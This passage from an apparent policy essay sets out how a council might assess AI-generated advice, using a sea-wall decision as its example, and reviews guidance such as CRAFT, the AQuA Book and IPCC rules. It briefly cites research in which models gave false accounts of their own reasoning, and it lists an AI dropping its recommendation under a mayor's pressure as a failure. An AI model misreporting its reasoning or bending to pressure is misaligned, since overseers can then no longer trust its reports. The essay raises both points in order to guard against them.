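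The warnings in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment had almost identical effects, which makes the result hard to interpret. Participants might care equally about dependence, appeals and clear explanations, or they might react badly to any warning about AI. In a separate test with 301 people, each warning changed the belief it was meant to change. For example, people who read about dependence were more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI. But the researchers did not include a warning unrelated to control, such as one about the electricity AI uses. If that had lowered trust by the same amount, the result would have had little to do with control.

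They also tested only the absence of these safeguards. Participants were warned that people could not fully challenge a decision, but none read about an appeal panel overturning one. Adding an appeal panel might raise trust by less than the warning lowered it, because people often react more strongly to bad news than to good.

Researchers could test co-production directly by writing four versions of a report on the town's sea wall, varying whether AI or a consultant did the analysis and whether residents helped choose the options. If residents' involvement raised ratings equally for both kinds of analysis, people would be responding to participation itself. If it raised them more for AI, participation would be making up for something people think AI lacks. Researchers could test the other properties the same way, for example by adding a list of conditions that would change the recommendation.

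### The limits of vignettes

Even that experiment would measure perceived rather than deserved legitimacy, because participants know only what the researchers tell them. If a vignette states that residents helped to choose the options, participants have no reason to ask which residents, or whether anyone listened to them. People in a real dispute would ask both questions early on, and the police in Birmingham showed how misleading a short statement about consultation can be.

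In several of the experiments, ratings differed for reasons other than the quality of the advice. Every participant in the EU experiment saw the same budget, but those who read that AI alone had set it thought it less likely to achieve its goals. The health advice that participants marked down for being surprising was accurate.

Ratings can also rise without good reason. Fulay and colleagues fixed every result in advance and selected the profiles on the chart so that average support would match it. Somebody who wanted a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while an opponent saw the reverse. The majority was false even though the recordings were genuine. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own voice among the recordings reassured them. This design was reasonable for an experiment about losing, but a government could use the same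 display to win trust for a decision that had no majority behind it.

Participants' ratings of AI advice are not evidence of whether people ought to accept it. A vignette usually gives only a sentence or two about how the advice was produced, which is too little to judge whether they should.

People's answers to vignettes may also differ from what they would do in a real dispute. Participants spent a median of six and a half minutes on Wuttke and colleagues' survey, and their answers did not affect their taxes or benefits. It is much easier to tell a researcher that one would accept losing an imaginary vote than to accept losing an oyster bed. Most participants in these experiments were also members of the general public, whereas the hardest people to satisfy in a real dispute are often a small group with a great deal to lose.

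Giving people time to learn and argue would remove one of these weaknesses. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a Deliberative Poll, an in-depth consultation designed to find out citizens' considered views. Opinions that survive discussion are a better basis for policy than first impressions, but they can still be mistaken if the organisers leave out something important. Vignettes are still useful for finding out what people notice and what worries them. For example, if advice on a sea wall gets a low score for influence from residents, the council knows to ask them what they would have changed.

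## How to assess AI advice before it is used

If residents would have changed something in the advice on a sea wall, the council needs to know before it votes. The assessment described here is for use between receiving AI advice and acting on it. It combines the credibility, salience and legitimacy framework, the four properties, and existing guidance on government analysis. No public body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

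Someone other than the adviser has to carry out the assessment. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide for people who produce or commission analysis for the UK government, requires someone other than the analyst to formally check the work, even when the job is quick and simple. In a contested decision, the assessor should also be independent of officials who want a particular answer. The coastal town could ask an engineer from another county whom both the homeowners and the swimmers accept.

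### The six steps

1. Name the decision and the affected groups. The assessor writes down who will decide, which options they can choose and who could gain or lose. She publishes the list so that people can add themselves.
2. Record what the AI contributed. The record covers the model and its version, the prompts, the documents it used and what people changed afterwards.
3. Check credibility and salience. The assessor traces the main claims to their sources and recalculates any figure that could change the recommendation. She also asks whether the advice will arrive in time and whether it covers options the council really has.
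4. Test revisability, debatability, co-production and locality one at a time, each with its own evidence.
5. Let opposed groups judge the advice separately.
6. Release the advice, repair it, restrict its use or reject it, and publish the reasons.

How much the assessor can record depends on who ran the system. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) distinguishes two roles that the IPCC could take, either as a "producer" that runs AI tools itself or as an "assessor" that judges AI analyses others have published. A council that runs the system can save everything, but one that buys a report from a consultant may never see the prompts unless the contract entitles it to them.

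The system's explanation of its advice is weak evidence at any step. Al Khourdajie cites research in which models used a hidden, unreliable cue to reach a correct answer, then gave a plausible but false account of their reasoning. The assessor should therefore test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it and seeing whether the advice changes. A critic of GPT-4's policy scores could use this test.

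In the fifth step, the groups work separately so that a confident group can't sway a hesitant one. Each group judges the question, the options and the measures before it sees the recommendation, because people who like an outcome tend to think better of the process. It then reads the full advice and says whether the adviser has included its main objection, worded it fairly and answered it. A group can answer yes to all of these questions and still oppose the wall.

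The four possible verdicts have different consequences:

- Release allows the council to use the advice for the decision named in the first step, with the assessment attached.
- Repair sends the advice back for a specific change, after which the assessor repeats every test that the change could affect.
- Restriction limits the council to the parts that passed, such as the flood maps but not the recommendation.
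- Rejection keeps the advice out of the council's papers altogether, since even a discredited recommendation can shape the discussion that follows.

Al Khourdajie separates "addressable" limitations of language models, which better engineering may reduce, from "inherent" ones, which call for rules about use. The same distinction can help the council decide whether to correct the advice or restrict how it uses the system. The adviser can replace an invented reference within an hour. But if nobody can explain how a system weighs conflicting studies, another draft won't help, and the council should use the system only for tasks where people can check the results.

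### The sea wall assessed

Suppose an AI system has recommended the wall, using the costs that leave out the beach.

| What the assessor examines | Evidence she needs | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and groups | A published list of options, decision makers, winners and losers | The list omits the next village, which would lose sand |
| The AI's contribution | Prompts, documents, model version and later edits | Nobody can say who chose which costs to count |
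| Credibility | A source for each cost, and a second engineer's estimate of the flood damage | The damage figure comes from a report that does not exist |
| Salience | Storm heights for this coast, before the budget vote | The advice gives only the average sea level in 2100 |
| Revisability | A list of conditions that would change the advice, and repeated trials of them | The system drops the wall because the mayor insists |
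| Debatability | A list of measures and omitted options, and a recalculation by an opponent | Nothing tells readers that the beach is missing |
| Co-production | A dated change to the question or measures that residents confirm they made | The minutes show a meeting, but nothing changed after it |
| Locality | Local tide records, residents' accounts of past storms and a named person who answers to the council | The flood model assumes a rocky coast |
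| Judgements of opposed groups | Separate written answers from homeowners and swimmers | The swimmers cannot find their objection |

This advice could easily pass the tests of credibility and salience, because the arithmetic is right and the council needs an answer on exactly these options. It would fail on debatability and co-production. The right verdict is to repair the advice, since the adviser can add the value of the beach. If the beach is valued at more than 10 million, the recommendation changes from building the wall to waiting. The assessor then has to check credibility again, because the value of the beach is a new figure. If the council chose that figure, the adviser should label it as a choice rather than a measurement.

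The assessor should also try changes in combination. Suppose a new survey lowers the cost of waiting under high sea-level rise from 130 million to 125 million. On its own, this leaves the wall as the best option. So does valuing the beach at 8 million. But if both are true, the wall's maximum regret is 48 million and that of waiting is 47 million, so waiting wins. For beach values up to 10 million, the wall has the smallest maximum regret only if

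cost of waiting under high rise > 110 + 2 × value of the beach

with both amounts in millions. An adviser who listed the two conditions separately would have told the truth about each and still misled a resident who believed half of both.

### Why an average would hide a failure

If a council scores each criterion from 0 to 10 and averages the results, a high average can hide a serious failure on one criterion. Suppose the advice scores 9 for credibility, salience, revisability, debatability and locality but 1 for co-production, because no resident had any part in it. Its average is about 7.7, which is higher than the average for advice that scored 7 on everything.

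Weights do not solve the problem. If the failed criterion has weight *w* and the others share the rest, the average is

9(1 − *w*) + 1*w* = 9 − 8*w*

The weighted average falls below a pass mark of 5 only if *w*, the weight on the failed criterion, is more than one half. Only one criterion can have more than half the weight, so whatever weights the council chooses, advice can fail this badly on any one of at least five of the six criteria and still pass. Averaging across people has the same problem. If 80 homeowners rate the advice at 9 and 20 swimmers rate it at 1, the mean is 7.4, which is above the pass mark.

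A separate verdict on each criterion avoids this and fits the framework's idea of thresholds. Research has not established where those thresholds lie or which properties are necessary, so the council has to set its own standard. The Government Analysis Function requires analysts to follow its recommendations or explain why they have not. A council could likewise state in the first step which properties it will require, what evidence would be enough, and why it has exempted any. It might reasonably decide that a forecast of tomorrow's tide does not need co-production. Swimmers will have good reason to be suspicious of an exemption granted only after the advice has failed the test.

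### Recording lasting disagreement

Repair will not make everybody agree, but the assessor can still record each dispute in a form that helps the council decide, with each group writing its own entry. The figures here are invented.

| Question | Homeowners | Swimmers | What the council can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would waiting cost if the sea rises fast? | 130 million | 105 million | Commission another survey, and publish the range meanwhile |
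| How much is the beach worth? | 5 million | 30 million | Vote on it, and state which value it adopted and why |
| Was three weeks long enough to read the advice? | Yes | No | Allow more time, or explain why it cannot |

The middle row matters most because it is a conflict of values. The record should show that the groups want different things and that the recommendation changes at 10 million. Describing the conflict as uncertainty about the value of the beach might lead readers to expect an expert to resolve it.

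Each group signs only to confirm that its own position is stated fairly. A group that refuses to sign doesn't get a veto, but the record includes its refusal and its reasons. The IPCC's "Contested Erratum" is a precedent for an official document that leaves a disagreement open.

### Existing guidance

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose five principles for policymakers:

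- control: officials choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and remain able to work without the model;
- rigour: they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources;
- accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed;
- fairness: they identify who or what the model under-represents, and look for sources beyond it;
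- transparency: they disclose more as the model's role grows from improving the language to supplying the substance.

CRAFT is an academic proposal and is not binding. Fourie and colleagues follow their own transparency rule by disclosing that a language model helped them collect and synthesise sources and drafted their summary table. They argue that disclosure supports legitimacy only where the other four principles are already in place. Those principles resemble a threshold, since a department can't make up for poor checking by being open about it.

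CRAFT is weakest on revisability, since it does not require a list of conditions that would change the advice. Its transparency principle concerns the model's role, so an official could comply and still leave out the value weights. Its fairness principle partly supports co-production and locality, because it would let affected people point out whom a policy has excluded, but it gives them no part in setting the question.

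The Government Analysis Function covers analysis of every kind and usually treats AI models as "black boxes", whose inner workings people cannot easily see or explain. Its guide recommends a log that describes each assumption, estimates its effect and reliability, and records who made and approved it, along with a similar log for decisions. Analysts should also record whether their work has a limited lifespan or depends on particular conditions. These records would support debatability and revisability well if opponents could read them.

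The guide gives less prominence to participation. It defines four roles: the commissioner, who asks for the analysis, the analyst, the assurer and the approver. None of these roles is assigned to the people a decision affects, though a stakeholder may approve assumptions. One criterion for good-quality analysis is that it is "accepted by its commissioners", which in the coastal town means the council. The guide's named principles do not include co-production or locality, although analysts following it should understand the context of a problem and check that their work suits its intended use.

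The guide has some official force. It uses "shall" for requirements, such as separating the analyst from the assurer, and "should" for recommendations. But the government's wider standard for analysis says only that people "should" follow the guide's detailed advice, which in these standards means they must either comply or explain why they haven't. The guide is written mainly for central government, so a town council would probably be using guidance meant for others.

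In 2025 Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, issued a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It makes authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must justify that use, show that it does not compromise the review's rigour, and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The position covers reviews written for these organisations and does not bind a ministry that summarises evidence for itself.

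NICE, which recommends treatments to the health service in England, published a position on AI-generated evidence in 2024. It expects organisations that submit such evidence to explain why they used AI, keep people involved and report their methods clearly. A drug company that wants a favourable recommendation has an obvious reason to comply, although the position is not law. Cochrane and NICE mainly protect credibility with their positions, and the disclosures they ask of authors help with debatability. Neither makes revisability, co-production or locality a condition for using AI, although both involve patients in other parts of their work.

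The IPCC has been stricter about what AI may write, despite heavy pressure to save time. According to Al Khourdajie, the number of studies cited in its first assessment was equal to about 60% of the climate literature in a leading index, compared with only about 15% for its sixth. In background material for two workshops held in February 2026, the IPCC (2026) describes the rules for its special report on cities. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, with checks and documentation. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and staff check everything the authors submit.

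Under these rules, the thirteen climate scientists who used an AI assistant to draft a report on Atlantic currents could not have written a chapter that way. For its latest *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme similarly barred authors from putting generated text directly into the manuscript, and required prior approval and public disclosure of any use of generative AI.

The rules apply to one IPCC report's authors. The background material left open when the panel should have mandatory standards for all its work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the panel agreed in March 2026 to consider a review of its principles and procedures at future sessions. The IPCC (2026) also published a report on the workshop about diverse knowledge systems. It covers topics close to co-production and locality, but states that the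 panel has not endorsed its recommendations.

The AI rules that the IPCC describes do little to address the four properties, although the declarations help with debatability. The background material does raise the good question, relevant to revisability, of how anyone in 2029 could reproduce a finding that relied on a 2026 model. Some of its claims about what AI cannot do, such as reason about new situations, are already too strong. But its argument that people should deliberate over scope, emphasis and framing does not depend on those claims, because these choices involve values. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues likewise describe the panel's choices about AI as sociopolitical challenges as well as technical decisions.

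The largest gap in this guidance is co-production, meaning the involvement of affected people in producing the advice. A department could satisfy every one of these documents with accurate, well-documented advice on a question those people would never have asked.

### Can legitimacy be judged before use?

One might object, with some justification, that advisers earn legitimacy only in use. Residents find out whether an adviser admits mistakes only after it has made one, so an assessment in advance can test little more than promises. For example, the UK's Department for Education made an error in calculating school funding for 2024–25. According to the Government Analysis Function, it then ran an internal review and published an independent one, which praised the team for taking responsibility. Schools could not have known beforehand that the department would respond this way.

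But some faults can be seen before the advice is used and cannot be corrected afterwards. Anyone who checks the first table for the beach can see that it is missing, and once the town builds the wall, the beach will be gone and it will be too late to correct the table. The assessment can therefore show that advice does not yet deserve trust, even though it cannot show that the adviser will continue to deserve it.

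Every release should be provisional. The council sets a review date, when the assessor checks which objections arose during use, how long the adviser took to answer them, and whether any changed the advice. A system that has answered objections well for several years may need fewer checks next time, but one that has ignored them should lose its release, even if its forecasts were good.

### When there is no time

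In an emergency, such as a storm due to reach the town in three days, there is no time for two rounds of meetings about which streets to evacuate. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts who are short of time to deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner which risks remain. If they could not check the work sufficiently, that should be stated in writing.

The town could shorten the assessment in the same way. The assessor records what the AI did, has an engineer check the predicted water level, and phones the lifeboat crew and the care home nearest the sea. The council then releases the advice for the evacuation only, with a notice that lists the skipped checks and names the person responsible. The release lapses after 72 hours unless the council renews it.

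Much of the work can also happen before the storm season. The Government Analysis Function suggests that checks on repeat runs of an analysis should focus on the model version and the new data. If residents have helped choose the measures and the assessor has tested the system beforehand, then in an emergency she needs only to confirm that it is the same system and that the tide readings are right.

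The council can easily withdraw a provisional release, but people cannot always undo what they did while it was in force. An evacuation can kill a frail patient, and so can waiting for better advice. The council must compare these dangers even if it has set a date to review the release. It also should not rely on a three-day release to start building a wall that would take three years.

### An assessment as a licence

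A council that has already decided to build could commission an assessment and cite a passing result whenever a swimmer complains. New York's lawyers defended closing fire stations by citing the analysis, and a certificate of legitimacy would have made their case look even stronger. Officials might also learn which records satisfy the assessor and produce those.

The assessor cannot rely on the adviser's colleagues to challenge a council's aims. The UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010* tells analysts to ensure that their work serves the public good and is "aligned to government policy and organisational objectives". That is sensible for civil servants, but the swimmers may be objecting to the council's objective itself.

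Several precautions would make a sham assessment harder. The council can publish the tests before it sees the advice, and say what it will do if the advice fails. The opposing groups can jointly choose the assessor and each add a test. The assessment can also include a statement that a pass allows the council to use the advice in its debate but doesn't support the wall itself.

The town could also test the assessor. According to the Government Analysis Function, Britain's energy department trains its staff with a deliberately sabotaged model. The swimmers and the homeowners could each plant a fault in practice versions of the advice, such as a missing village or a flood estimate from the wrong coast. An assessor who notices only half of these faults has a one in eight chance of catching three in a row.

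None of this would stop a determined council from ignoring a failed assessment or commissioning a more favourable one. But if the council had to publish both assessments, residents could at least see that it had sought a different result and ask the councillors why.
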